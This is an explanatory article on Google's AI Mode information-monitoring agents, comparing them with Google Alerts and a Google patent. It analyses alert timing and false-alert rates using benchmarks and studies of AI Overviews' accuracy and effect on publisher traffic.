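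Google had also started to use a different name for the feature. In the September post that Schwartz quotes, Stein wrote about "info monitoring capabilities" and didn't use the word "agent". Southern (2026), in *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally*, used the new name too. Stein didn't explain the change, but "monitoring" describes the feature better, because the flat hunter still has to ring the landlord. The examples were also more ordinary. Instead of athletes' sneaker deals, Stein suggested new restaurants nearby, products coming back into stock, and "local holiday stuff to do with the kids", which is very close to the example Reid gave in her May interview.

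## How new is a search that keeps running?

Searches that keep running are older than the web. In the 1960s, organisations were already using computers to compare new documents with people's stored interests, and Google has offered the public a simple version since 2003. Information agents are new mainly because people can word their requests more loosely. Google owns a patent, first filed in 2016, on delivering an answer later when a search can't provide one at first. The patent resembles part of what Reid described in May, but the overlap is much smaller than Montti claimed.

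### Stored interests before Google

In 1958 Hans Peter Luhn, a researcher at IBM, proposed a system that would keep a profile of what each person in an organisation worked on and send them new documents that matched it. Scientific libraries later ran such services, called "selective dissemination of information". A chemist might hand in a list of terms and get a regular printout of new articles that contained them.

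By the 1990s researchers called the field information filtering. In a 1992 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Nicholas Belkin and Bruce Croft compared it with ordinary searching, which serves a passing need rather than a lasting interest. They argued that the two problems are very close because both require a system to compare a description of a text with a description of what a person wants.

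If they were right, most of what engineers have learned about matching pages to queries also applies to standing queries. But filtering has a difficulty that ordinary search mostly avoids. A search engine can show its ten best results and let the user choose, while a filter that sends alerts immediately has to decide on each new document without knowing whether a better one will appear later.

Google Alerts brought filtering to anyone with an email address. The Next Web dates its launch to 2003. Users enter keywords and choose whether Google emails them new matching pages as it finds them, once a day or once a week. The Next Web also calls Alerts "never a mainstream hit". It gives no figures, but this is easy to believe, because a good alert requires the user to guess the words that a future page will contain.

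### How a keyword alert finds a match

An ordinary search engine keeps an index like the one at the back of a book, with a list of pages for every word. To answer a four-word query, it can look up the list for each word and keep the pages that appear on all four.

For standing queries, engineers can reverse this and index the queries instead. The system files each stored query under one of its words, preferably a rare one. When a new page comes in, the system looks up each word on the page, finds the queries filed under it, and checks whether the page has the rest of their words. With a million stored queries and a page of 300 different words, the system does 300 look-ups and checks only the queries they return, which is much less work than testing all million. Google hasn't explained how Alerts matches pages to queries, but any service of that size needs some shortcut like this.

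Suppose the Leeds flat hunter sets up an alert for the words "flat Leeds lift cat". A listing for a "flat in Leeds with lift, cat considered" contains all four words, so it triggers an alert. A listing for a "pet-friendly apartment near Leeds Dock with elevator" would suit them equally well, but it contains only one of the words and triggers no alert. A news story headed "Firefighters free cat from lift in Leeds flat" contains all four, so it triggers an alert too.

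Many filtering systems give each word a weight instead of requiring every word. Suppose "Leeds" counts for 3 points, "lift" and "cat" for 2 each and "flat" for 1, and the system sends anything that scores 6 or more. A listing that doesn't mention the cat now gets through with 6 points. The pet-friendly apartment still fails with 3, and the firefighters get the full 8. Adding a list of synonyms would let the apartment through, but it wouldn't keep the firefighters out.

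Keywords also can't express a rent limit. A search for "£1,200" won't match a page that advertises a flat at £1,150, because matching words doesn't involve comparing numbers. Specialised services solved this long ago by storing facts such as the rent or the fare in their own database fields. Property sites email people about new flats within a price range, and Google Flights tracks fares for a chosen trip. The separate fields make these alerts reliable, but the alerts can't cover a condition that has no field, such as a landlord who might be persuaded to accept a cat.

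### What a language model adds

A language model can identify the listing for the pet-friendly apartment as a match and rule out the firefighters' story because it isn't a listing, so the user no longer has to predict anybody's wording. This is probably the biggest advance over Google Alerts, and it makes a request like "events my children would like" possible.

The model can also combine information from several sources. A keyword alert checks each page separately, so if the rent is on the letting agent's site and the lift is on the developer's, neither page has all the words and the flat hunter gets no alert. An information agent could in principle combine the two. The Next Web gives the example of a stock-market agent that watches trading, follows financial news, summarises quarterly earnings and alerts the user to big price swings. Investors could already get each of these from some service,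 but they had to compare the results themselves to work out whether the earnings explained the swing.

Alerts also doesn't explain a change. It sends a headline, a snippet and a link. According to The Next Web, an information agent can tell the user why a development matters and compare competing views of it. The article came out in May, when Google hadn't yet released the agents, so it described what Google intended. The Next Web also said the agents' success would depend on how noisy their notifications turned out to be.

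Even pairing a language model with a repeated request wasn't quite new for Google, since the Gemini app already had features that run at set intervals. A scheduled request produces a message every Monday, for example, whether or not there is any news. Information agents add a trigger, so the message comes when there is news.

A Google Alert can also be easier for users to correct. Somebody who gets the firefighters' story can see at once why it matched, and can fix the alert by adding a word. After an unwanted alert from a language model, it may not be obvious which part of the request to change. Keyword matching also takes very little computing power. If Google uses words and database fields to find candidates and runs the model only on those, the new product contains a good deal of the older technology.

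The Next Web's article exaggerates when it ends by calling the future of search an agent that "already knows what you want before you ask". In the article's own example, the user does ask, by typing a request to be kept updated on cinema tickets for *The Mandalorian and Grogu*. Google's patent describes something a little closer, because its system can decide by itself to keep a question open.

### The patent and its continuations

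Google's patent *Autonomously providing search results post-facto, including in assistant context* (Wu, 2022) describes a system that detects when its search results are poor, saves the question, and gives the user an answer once a good one exists.

The patent belongs to a family of related documents. Most of the dates below come from *Autonomously providing search results post-facto, including in conversational assistant context* (2024), the European Patent Office's record of its own grant. The record also lists three grants each in Japan and South Korea, and one in China.

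| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 November 2016 | Google files the first application, an international one |
| 29 September 2017 | Google files the US application |
| 10 January 2022 | Google files a US continuation |
| 1 February 2022 | The US office grants the original as patent 11,238,116 |
| 10 April 2024 | The European office grants EP 3542282 |
| 30 April 2024 | The US office grants the continuation as patent 11,971,935 |
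| 5 February 2026 | The US office publishes another application, US20260037585A1 |

A continuation is a further patent application that reuses the description from an earlier one but has different claims. The claims are the numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing. The applicant can't add new technical material, so a continuation published in 2026 still describes an invention from the previous decade.

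Press reports about the last line of the table are confused. Montti gave two dates in July, February and April, and February is very probably right. *Google Confirms Persistent Search Agents at I/O 2026* (2026), a page from the marketing agency TechWyse, is the only source for the number and the exact day.

April may just be the month in which Montti first wrote about the continuation. Montti’s earlier Search Engine Journal article, *Google’s Patent On Autonomous Search Results* (2026), covered it on 16 April and gives only the February date. TechWyse reports instead that the patent office published one continuation in February and another in April, but it gives no number for the April document. The simplest explanation is that somebody mistook an article’s date for a patent’s.

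US20260037585A1, the 2026 document that Montti and TechWyse both call a patent, was a patent application when it was published. The USPTO, the American patent office, uses the code A1 at the end of a number for a published application and B2 for a granted patent that it had earlier published as an application. It is not established whether the office has since granted the patent.

Montti also suggested that the approaching developer conference might explain why Google filed the continuation "the month before," but Montti confused filing with publication. Google must have filed the application before the patent office published it in February, and the office decides when to publish. Google had also filed a continuation in January 2022, more than four years before it announced information agents. American rules allow a continuation only while an earlier application in the chain is still open,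 so companies often keep an application open for years in case they want different claims later. The 2026 application is weak evidence of a coming product because it shows only that Google still thinks the invention is worth some legal fees.

### A release date for Acme's widget

Wu explains the method with a fictional company, Acme, which is going to sell a widget. A user asks when the widget will come out. Acme hasn't announced a date, so the search finds pages about the widget but none that answer the question.

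An ordinary search engine would show those pages and stop. In Wu's method, the system also tests them, and Wu gives several possible tests. The system could require the top page's ranking score to reach a certain level. It could require one of its databases to mark something as an authoritative answer, the sort Google displays in a box above the other results. Or it could look up the widget in a database and check whether the "release date" field has a usable value. Montti lists the standards as quality, authority and completeness. Wu doesn't use the word "completeness", but it fairly describes the database field test.

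The system may also check that the query asks for something specific. Wu contrasts a question about when a team plays with the query "boxer dogs", which only names a topic. Clues include words such as "when" and "who", a question mark, and the speaker's intonation if the query is spoken. The system could also use templates, such as one for the release date of any film. This check prevents it from saving every vague search that produces mediocre results.

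The widget question fails the test, so the system stores it with a record of who asked. In one version, a message above the results says there are no "great results" and offers to notify the user when there is a "better" one, and the system stores the question only if the user accepts. In another, the system tells the user it doesn't know the date, shows two links, and saves the question without asking.

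Then the system waits for an answer. It can run the query again at intervals, or another part of the search engine can notify it when a page is marked as authoritative for that question. It can also watch the database entry. In Wu's example, the kick-off time field for a match between Team A and Team B is missing or set to "unknown" until it changes to 19:00. These methods are close to the two approaches an information agent could take, but Google could have arrived at either without Wu's patent.

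Hours, days or weeks later, Acme announces the date. The system can then send a notification to the user's phone, or wait until the user next talks to an automated assistant. An automated assistant is a program that people speak or type to, like the Google Assistant, announced six months before the first filing. In Wu's example, the user asks for the day's weather. The assistant gives the forecast and then adds the widget's release date, although nobody has mentioned widgets in that conversation. If the user typed the original question on a phone, a kitchen speaker could read out the answer.

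Wu waits until the user is already dealing with the assistant because an answer then disturbs them less than a notification would, and may use less computing power. This seems fine for the widget, but it would be a bad way to learn that concert tickets had gone on sale, because they might sell out before the user next spoke to the assistant. The version that saves questions without asking also has no reliable way to tell whether people still care three weeks later about something they looked up for a friend or out of idle curiosity.

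### What the claims cover

All of this comes from the patent's description. The legal protection depends on the claims, and those in the 2022 US patent are much narrower.

All nine claims have the same core. A user asks an automated assistant a question, and no result is marked in a database as an authoritative answer. The system watches until it finds such an answer in a resource (Wu's word for a web page or database entry) that it didn't find the first time. Later, in a separate conversation, the user enters something unrelated. The assistant responds to that, then answers the old question without further prompting. Some claims add the offer to notify the user, and others add the second device.

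So the claims of the American patent that started the series don't cover a plain push notification, the version of Wu's idea that looks most like an information agent's alert. They also don't seem to cover the match between Team A and Team B, if the entry for the match was among the first results and only its kick-off time was added later. Google may have obtained wider claims in other members of the family, or may be asking for them in the 2026 application.

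Montti's articles list six scenarios that would "trigger" the invention, and TechWyse repeats them. All six have some basis in the description, but they look different when compared with the claims of the 2022 patent.

| Trigger in the press accounts | Is it in the 2022 US claims? |
| --- | --- |
| No result meets the standard for quality or authority | Partly, because a test of authority is compulsory and a quality score alone isn't enough |
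| There are results, but no definitive answer among them | Yes, if "definitive" means marked as authoritative |
| The information doesn't exist yet | Not as a separate condition, though it is one reason why the test might fail |
| The query seeks a specific answer and gets none | The claims don't require a specific question, which is optional in the description |
| Something that lacked the information later gains it | Only if it wasn't among the first results |
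| An earlier result improves enough to pass | No, because the answer has to come from an additional resource |

The first four rows describe the same trigger, the failure of the test, with different reasons for the failure or an extra check on the question. The last two apply when the system finds the answer, after it has been watching for a while, so they don't trigger saving a query. The six rows therefore contain only one way for a search to become persistent, and a user can't trigger it just by asking the system to watch something.

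The assistant was already part of the 2022 patent, although Montti's articles also present it as the main change in the 2026 continuation. It is in the older patent's title, and every claim in that patent requires it. The 2026 application may use the assistant differently.

### Does the patent match what Reid described?

Montti wrote that Reid's description matches the patent "exactly". One part of the I/O passage does match quite well. The widget's release date is the kind of thing Reid said people have to keep checking. In both cases Google keeps a request after the user has left, compares it with information that appears later, and contacts the user without waiting for them to ask again. Both also aim to spare people repeated searches, though Wu puts more stress on the computing power this saves.

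Reid's own examples fit Wu's system even less well. She wants to hear "whenever the theater has a new show" or the museum has a new exhibition. Suppose she types "what's on at the theatre" into Wu's system. The theatre's website lists this month's programme, so the search finds a good answer, the test succeeds, and the system stores nothing. That answer will be out of date next month, but Wu's method deals only with questions that have no answer.

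Her stock-market example doesn't fit either. At any moment the system can give a good, authoritative answer to whether the market meets the user's conditions, and that answer is usually no. The user wants to know when it becomes yes, and has to say so, because the system can't tell from an ordinary search for a share price that someone wants to hear about a future combination of prices.

The patent and the product differ mainly in what starts the search. Wu's system begins with a failed search, while an information agent begins with an instruction to keep watch. In that respect the product is closer to Google Alerts than to the patent, since Alerts users also say in advance what they want to hear about. The patent's method also ends once it delivers the answer, which makes sense for a release date, whereas Reid's theatre request continues until she cancels it.

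The two also use different technology. Wu describes software that labels parts of speech, works out the grammar of a sentence, identifies the people and companies in it, and determines that "it" refers to Acme's widget. These were normal tools in 2016. The answer then comes from a single resource that passes the test. Google promises that an information agent will reason across many sources and write an update from them, which the patent doesn't describe. Engineers can replace the language software and keep the rest of a design, so these differences don't rule out a connection, but they leave very little support for "exactly".

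Montti was more careful in another sentence, writing only that Google "may be actually putting this system into play". TechWyse went further and called the May announcement the "operational deployment" of a search model that Google had been developing in its patents. Neither cites anyone at Google who connects the patent to the information agents. The two resemble each other mostly in features that Google Alerts and earlier library services also have, so Google could have built the agents without using Wu's invention.

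The feature closest to the patent came in September, when AI Mode started suggesting tasks while people search. Its offer to watch for sold-out boots is much like the offer to notify Wu's user about the widget. Google hasn't said what prompts these suggestions. If disappointing results are one of the causes, the feature resembles Wu's method more than anything Reid described in May does.

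## How well can it judge when to alert, and what to say?

Google hasn't published error rates for information agents, and nobody outside the company seems to have measured them. The best evidence comes from tests of other agents that wait for something to happen. Those agents do well when the condition is simple and appears on a page they are already watching, and badly when they have to judge from the news whether something has happened. A study of AI Overviews, which bears on the wording of an update, found that the pages Google cited didn't support about one claim in nine.

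An information agent can fail in four ways. Suppose a flat that fits the Leeds request goes online in the morning. The agent might not send an alert until the evening, after somebody else has taken the flat. It might never send one. It might send an alert about another flat that doesn't fit because it has only one bedroom. Or it might pick the right flat but get the rent wrong. The user will probably discover most of these mistakes, but if the agent sends nothing for a month, they can't tell whether there were no suitable flats or the agent missed them.

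### How long the user waits

The simplest kind of agent checks at fixed intervals. If the checks are I hours apart and a flat is equally likely to appear at any moment between them, the user waits I/2 hours on average to hear about it, or 12 hours with a daily check.

A listing that disappears quickly may never be online during a check. If checks run every I hours and a listing stays up for L hours, where L is less than I, the chance that a check catches it is L/I. A daily check therefore has a 3/24, or 12.5%, chance of catching a flat that is online for three hours, however good the language model is. The flats it does catch stay online for another hour and a half on average.

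| Time between checks | Average delay | Chance of catching a flat listed for 3 hours | Chance of catching tickets on sale for 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% | 17% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 100% | 67% |

These figures assume that events happen at random times, but flats aren't listed at random. If letting agents post most of their listings between nine and noon, a daily check at noon would catch nearly all those that stay up for three hours, while one at three in the morning would catch none.

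The intervals in the table are roughly those of Google's other products. Li mentioned two Gemini app features in June. Scheduled actions ran at most once a day, and Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks in the background for paying subscribers, ran every 15 minutes. Scheduled actions don't run at exact times either. According to 9to5Google, they run "within an hour of the selected time".

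Spark's shortest interval now seems to be longer. Google's help page *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists hourly as the most frequent option. The page is more recent than Li's article, because it mentions access for Pro subscribers in the United States, which began on 16 July according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Google may have lengthened the interval, or Li may have meant how often Spark looked for new events. The difference between 15 minutes and an hour is small for a flat hunter.

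Spark also has "topic monitors", which look much like information agents. For example, a user can ask for an email whenever somebody announces a new food pop-up in their city. Google improved these monitors on 30 June, but its help page still describes them as "not ideal for tracking fast-moving data" or for urgent tasks. The page gives the example of asking to be told immediately when tickets go on sale.

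Google has been much less cautious about Search, where Stein promised immediate updates. Google hasn't said whether Search shares any software with Spark, so the warning about Spark may not apply. Still, it would be unwise to rely on an information agent for a concert that could sell out in ten minutes until somebody has measured how quickly its alerts arrive.

Google says a Spark schedule may also run late or not at all if the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks running, or if the Gemini app is unusually busy. If information agents also slow down when traffic is heavy, the delays would be worst during big news events, when many people are waiting for the same news.

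### When an alert is worth sending

Even when the agent finds a flat in time, it still has to decide whether to mention it. Suppose the flat near Leeds Dock whose landlord will "consider" pets has probability p of suiting the user. If a correct alert brings benefit b and a false one does harm c, sending the alert is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. Staying silent is worth nothing, so the agent should send the alert when p is greater than c/(b + c).

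Someone who badly needs a flat might value an alert about a good one nine times as much as they dislike wasting a minute on a false alert. The threshold is then 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, so the agent should send alerts even when they are probably wrong. A sneaker collector might value a correct alert as much as they dislike a false one, which puts the threshold at 50%. Someone who hates their phone buzzing at work might dislike a false alert three times as much as they value a correct one, and then the agent should wait until it is 75% sure.

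*PRISM* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this rule for assistants that offer help without being asked. Its threshold depends on how bad false alarms are compared with misses, and on how likely the user is to need help. When the estimate is close to the threshold, the system evaluates the case again with slower reasoning. It raised fewer false alarms than the alternatives while catching the same share of real needs, and it used less slow reasoning. An information agent could do something similar by checking the building's website for a borderline flat but skipping that step for a clear mismatch, such as a bungalow in York.

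The rule is hard to apply because users don't tell Google what b and c are. Google could estimate them from which alerts people open, but people also open alerts that turn out to be useless. False alerts also do more harm as they add up. The tenth in a day might make the user turn off notifications, and then they would miss the correct alerts too.

The probability has to be right too. If an agent gives each of a hundred flats a 70% chance of suiting the user, about 70 of them should suit the user. An overconfident model will send too many alerts even if Google has set the threshold perfectly.

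### Why rare events bring false alerts

False alerts are hard to avoid because most new pages are irrelevant to any given request. Suppose the Leeds agent checks 10,000 new items, of which 5 are suitable flats. If it recognises 80% of the suitable flats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 9,995 items, it will send 4 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

So an agent that rejects 99.9% of irrelevant items is still wrong in about 71% of its alerts. To send only one false alert for every four correct ones, it would have to flag about 0.01% of irrelevant items, a tenth as many.

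This makes published error rates easy to misread. *ProEvent* (2026), a test for assistants that act unprompted, measures a "false detection rate", the share of moments when the user needed nothing but the assistant acted anyway. The "false positive rate" in *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (2026) sounds like the same thing, but it is the share of alerts that experts judged irrelevant or already dealt with. The Leeds agent scores 0.1% on the first kind of measure and 71% on the second.

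The system in *Context Graphs* did much better, with an average of 11%. It watched simulated company data about contracts, technical incidents and sales, with 200 events in each scenario, so it had far fewer irrelevant items to misjudge than it would on the open web. The system also cut the average time before someone learned of a problem from 47 minutes to less than half a minute. But the 47 minutes was the average wait until a user's next question, so almost any automatic alert would have been faster.

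People who build filtering systems have long worked on this trade-off. Around 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a filtering contest at its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Systems read a stream of documents and decided, one at a time, which to pass on. In the contest's later years, under one of the main scores, a system earned two points for each relevant document it sent and lost one for each irrelevant document.

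That score is the earlier rule with b = 2 and c = 1, so a system should send a document if the chance that it is relevant is more than one in three. The Leeds agent would get 8 points for its correct alerts and lose 10 for its false ones, for a total of −2, which is worse than the 0 an agent would score by never sending anything. Many flat hunters would still prefer the Leeds agent, because they would happily put up with ten false alerts to hear about four good flats, which means that b is far more than twice c for them.

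Google can reduce false alerts by filtering items before a language model reads them. If a simple filter for place and number of bedrooms cuts the 10,000 items to 100 and keeps all 5 matches, only 95 irrelevant ones remain. These are harder to reject because they are two-bedroom flats in Leeds that are unsuitable in less obvious ways. But even if the model wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would send about 5 false alerts instead of 10.

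Checking more often can cause more false alerts. If the agent judges nine unsuitable flats afresh every 15 minutes, it makes 864 judgements a day. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would send nearly one false alert a day about flats it had already rejected. The real number would probably be lower, because a model tends to give the same answer to the same page. A record of earlier decisions would mostly solve the problem, which is another reason to think Google's agents keep one.

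### Ten minutes of waiting

A reviewer can use an information agent for a week and count the false alerts. Missed alerts are harder to count, because someone has to watch the same sources independently to know what the agent should have found. Researchers avoid this problem by building a small test environment in which they know everything that happens.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a stock-trading site and a job board. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, wrote 100 tasks of up to ten minutes each. In 38, the agent only has to watch and report, as in "let me know when it reaches at least $500". Another 42 also require it to do something along the way, such as opening messages to look for an attachment. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching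 at the end.

They tried two ways of waiting. In one, the model sets how long to wait, then checks the page and chooses its next action. In the other, a simple program compares the page with an earlier copy once a second and sends the model only what has changed. The table gives the results for the best of the three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting.

| GPT-5.4's results | Program watches for changes | Model sleeps and looks again |
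| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on all 100 tasks | 75% | 68% |
| Tasks that only need watching | 92% | 76% |
| Tasks that also need action | 50% | 60% |
| Tasks where the event never happens | 95% | 70% |
| Median reaction time | 52 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 |

The 92% is encouraging for simple requests, though it may be slightly too high, because an agent that wrongly reported an event before it happened would fail, but one that made the same mistake afterwards would pass. The reaction times are also encouraging. The model needs less than a minute once the event is on the page, so most of the delay in a real product will come from how often it checks and how soon Google finds the page.

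The 70% arose because GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up before the time was over and reported that it hadn't found anything, which is a little different from a false alert. The user would have received a pointless message and then nothing more, even if the event happened five minutes later. The other OpenAI model, the much older GPT-4o, never made this mistake with the same tool, though it succeeded on only 46% of tasks overall.

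Maldaner and colleagues then lengthened the tasks to as much as 40 minutes. Success with the program fell only from 75% to 69%, and the median cost was $0.48. When the model managed its own sleep, success fell from 68% to 56% and the cost rose to $4.65. These results are good evidence for having cheap software do the waiting and calling the language model only when something changes, which is one of the two approaches open to Google.

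The program did worse on tasks that needed action, probably because it watches only the page that is open. An information agent has a much bigger version of that problem, because nobody tells it which page the news will appear on.

SentinelBench also leaves out ambiguous cases. One task was to report any message about a failure of a site's payment system, and some of the background messages described trouble on its checkout page. It wasn't clear whether those should count, so the researchers replaced them. That was reasonable for a test that needs right answers, but an information agent looking for apartments that allow pets would have to decide whether to alert the user to a listing that says "pets considered".

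### Weeks of real news

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents over much longer periods and with real events. The researchers recorded news, prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards and replayed them on a simulated clock, so an agent could see only what had been public at that moment. The tests used eight language models and eight tasks lasting from two weeks to two months. The researchers chose models cheap enough to run for weeks and left out the most powerful ones.

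Scores varied widely by task. Several models got 100% on picking ten popular Reddit posts from the previous day for a daily digest, and several got 100% on reporting market prices every hour. The best score for sending an alert before a sharp price move on a prediction market, where people bet on events, was 16.8 out of 100.

That last score is an F1 score, which combines the share of events the agent caught with the share of its alerts that were right. The Leeds agent with 4 correct and 10 false alerts would score 42. This task is an unfair guide to information agents, because the agent had to warn of the move up to a day before it started, while Google promises to report changes, which is much easier than predicting them.

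Another task is closer to what Google promises. The agent followed 60 questions about elections, conflicts, companies and the economy for 45 days, and had one chance per question to say when the news showed it was settled. In each of the three runs, 27 questions were settled and 33 stayed open. GPT-5.6 luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, had the best average score, 20.0.

The scoring penalized correct answers that came early or late, but an agent that got all 27 right and was two days late each time would still have scored about 37. So the agents must have missed many events, announced things that hadn't happened, or been very late.

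Google's agents may well do better than those in ReLiveGym, which searched a news archive with a keyword tool, because Google has a far larger index and could use stronger models. It is also easier to tell that a theatre has announced a new show than that a political dispute is over. The result therefore matters most for requests about whether something has ended, such as "tell me when the strike is settled". If a union accepted an offer on Monday and put it to a vote the following week, a hasty agent would send its alert on Monday.

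Agents did much better when the event was precise and came from an official source. In one task, they tracked 33 companies for two months and had to enter the details of 63 financial reports into a web form before the stock market next opened. The best average was 85%. This suggests that agents may also do better with Google's own sports or finance data than with the open web.

Jin and colleagues also compared ways of waking the agent. A model could choose how long to sleep, write a small program to keep watch, or run on a fixed schedule to which it could add extra times. None of these was always best. On the financial reports, GPT-5.6 luna scored 10% when it chose how long to sleep and 76% when it wrote a program. In a forecasting task, agents did worse on the fixed schedule, where they woke most often and kept pushing their forecasts towards a confident yes or no. Many of those forecasts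 were wrong. An information agent with that habit would send too many alerts.

Some failures were stranger. One agent running on Claude Haiku delivered its daily digest for a week, was inactive for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. A short product trial wouldn't reveal this failure. Another agent decided on its own to wait until a discussion had settled down before notifying the user, and missed its chance to send the alert.

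In the task of spotting popular Reddit posts early, a run that checked every six hours scored 38, while a run with the same model that checked every 12 hours scored 5.5. Delay explains part of the gap. A post earned no credit after six hours, so checking every 12 hours is too late for half the posts and should halve the average credit per post. The score fell by much more than half, so the slower run must also have chosen worse posts or been unlucky.

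In every task, repeating the same set-up accounted for more of the variation in scores than changing the model or the way it woke up. If information agents behave like this, two people who type the same request could get quite different service, and one reviewer's good or bad week would be very weak evidence of how good the product is.

A real agent also has to notice when something it has already reported stops being true. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) tests this by changing its simulated world without telling the agent, for instance by delaying a flight the user has booked. The agent will find out only if it remembers the booking and checks it again. If a landlord withdrew a flat, the flat hunter would want to know before taking an afternoon off to see it. Google hasn't said whether information agents send corrections.

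### Whether the message is right

There is better evidence about the accuracy of Google's AI answers, but it concerns answers to single questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They collected 7,583 Overviews, split them into factual claims, and had a language model compare 98,020 of those claims with the pages Google had cited. People rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

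The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these, 7.0% of all claims, didn't appear on any of the pages. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%.

One of the unsupported claims was that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the site AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. The claim may still be true, because the study checked only whether Google's citations supported each claim. It also left out cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the reported figure would fall to 5.3%. The true rate of unsupported claims is probably between 5.3% and the reported figure.

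A claim can also match its source and still be wrong. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* counts the statement that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. as loosely supported, although the page that gave this time was about the 2025 ceremony. An information agent waiting for this year's summer camp registration could easily mistake last year's date for this year's. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) both compares Overviews with their sources and grades the answers against criteria that doctors wrote.

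Google says publicly that Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from pages it has retrieved. The study supports a weaker version of this claim. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several language models with web access, in which sources failed to fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. Overviews look much better than that, although a whole response is more likely than a single claim to contain an error. But retrieval clearly doesn't remove the problem. Google is more cautious in its help pages than in its publicity, and its *“AI Mode” in Search Labs* warns that "AI responses may include mistakes".

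Better sources alone wouldn't solve it either, because a model can misread a good newspaper as easily as a bad one. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results, but the top three results were slightly more credible than the cited sites. More importantly, the credibility of sources was at most weakly related to how well claims were supported.

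These results apply only partly to information agents. In both products, a Google model writes a short text from web pages and links to them, so the same kinds of mistake are likely. But the study covered Overviews, not AI Mode, and Google has changed the models in both since April. An update about one flat is also simpler than an Overview, which contained 13 claims on average.

As a rough guide, suppose an update makes four claims, about the rent, the moving date, the lift and the cat. If each claim independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, 37% of updates will contain at least one unsupported claim. With a 5.3% chance, 20% will. The real figures should be lower because mistakes tend to cluster. If errors were independent at 11%, only about 22% of Overviews of average length would be free of unsupported claims, but 42% of the Overviews in the study were. Some of that gap comes from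 short Overviews, which contain fewer claims.

The subjects are different too, because an information agent's purpose is to report changing facts. Google says it holds back Overviews on "rapidly evolving" topics, but it doesn't do this very consistently. On 2 April, when NASA launched its Artemis II mission around the Moon, 32% of trending searches brought up an Overview, compared with 14% over the whole period. Tests of AI search can often avoid changing facts. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), for example, asks models about recent news but excludes questions whose answers may change.

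Weather searches show how hard it is to check facts that change. In the study's climate category, the cited pages supported only 48% of claims. Xu and colleagues think the Overviews were mostly right, because they gave temperatures from Google's live data and the forecast pages had changed by the time the researchers read them. Searches about school closures had the same problem. The pages an information agent links to will often have changed too, even when its update was correct. A flat hunter who gets an alert for £1,200, opens the link an hour later and sees £1,250 can't tell whether the agent misread the listing or the landlord raised the rent.

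## What happens to the websites that the agents read?

Websites will probably lose visits from people who used to check them repeatedly and gain some from people who never checked them. Nobody has published data that separates clicks on information agents' alerts from other clicks, so it isn't clear which effect is larger. The closest good evidence comes from a randomised experiment on AI Overviews, in which people clicked on ordinary results 38% less often when an Overview appeared. Site owners everywhere have been able to keep their pages out of Google's AI features since the end of August, and the UK has required Google to offer that choice since 3 December 2026.

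### Fewer checks, more alerts

Suppose 100 regulars check a theatre's website once a week, and the theatre announces new shows every ten weeks. The regulars make 1,000 visits between announcements, and most of those visits turn up nothing new. If they all have information agents check instead, each regular gets one message per announcement with the shows, the dates and a link. If 30% of them open the link, the website gets 30 visits.

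But Reid's argument about questions that people never ask suggests that agents could also bring websites more visitors. Many people would like to know about new shows but would never check every week, and an agent could send them to a site they had forgotten. The table adds some of these people to the theatre's regulars, and does the same for a summer camp whose parents check only twice before registration opens. All the numbers are invented.

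| | Theatre | Summer camp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who used to check | 100 | 100 |
| Visits each made before the news came | 10 | 2 |
| Total visits without agents | 1,000 | 200 |
| New people who set up an agent | 400 | 900 |
| Total alerts | 500 | 1,000 |
| Visits if 30% open the link | 150 | 300 |

Sites that people check most often stand to lose the most visits. The theatre loses 85% of its visits, while the camp gains 50%. If N people used to check k times each, M new people set up agents, and a share c of everyone alerted opens the link, visits rise when c(N + M) is greater than kN. To gain visits, the theatre would need more than 32 new people for every regular, while the camp needs about six.

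The camp still gains only if more than 20% of people open the link. That seems likely, because parents have to visit the site to register. It is less likely for a blogger whose whole story fits into the alert.

A visit is also worth more to some sites than others. The theatre sells tickets, and 150 people who have just heard about a new show may buy more of them than regulars did on 1,000 idle checks. A local news site funded by advertising earned a little from every idle check. It could also earn nothing from its reporting if the agent learns about the show from its article and then links to the theatre.

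### How much AI Overviews reduce clicks

The best study is Agarwal and Sen's (2026) experiment, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and followed their browsing for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, a browser extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual.

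On searches that triggered an Overview, the control group made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 in the group with hidden Overviews. Overviews cut these clicks by 38% and made a search with no click at all 33% more likely. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. By July, Agarwal (2026) reported slightly larger effects of 39.8% and 34.5%.

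Search Engine Journal reported that clicks "rose 38%" when the researchers removed Overviews, but a rise from 0.38 to 0.61 is about 60%. The 38% figure is the fall from 0.61 to 0.38.

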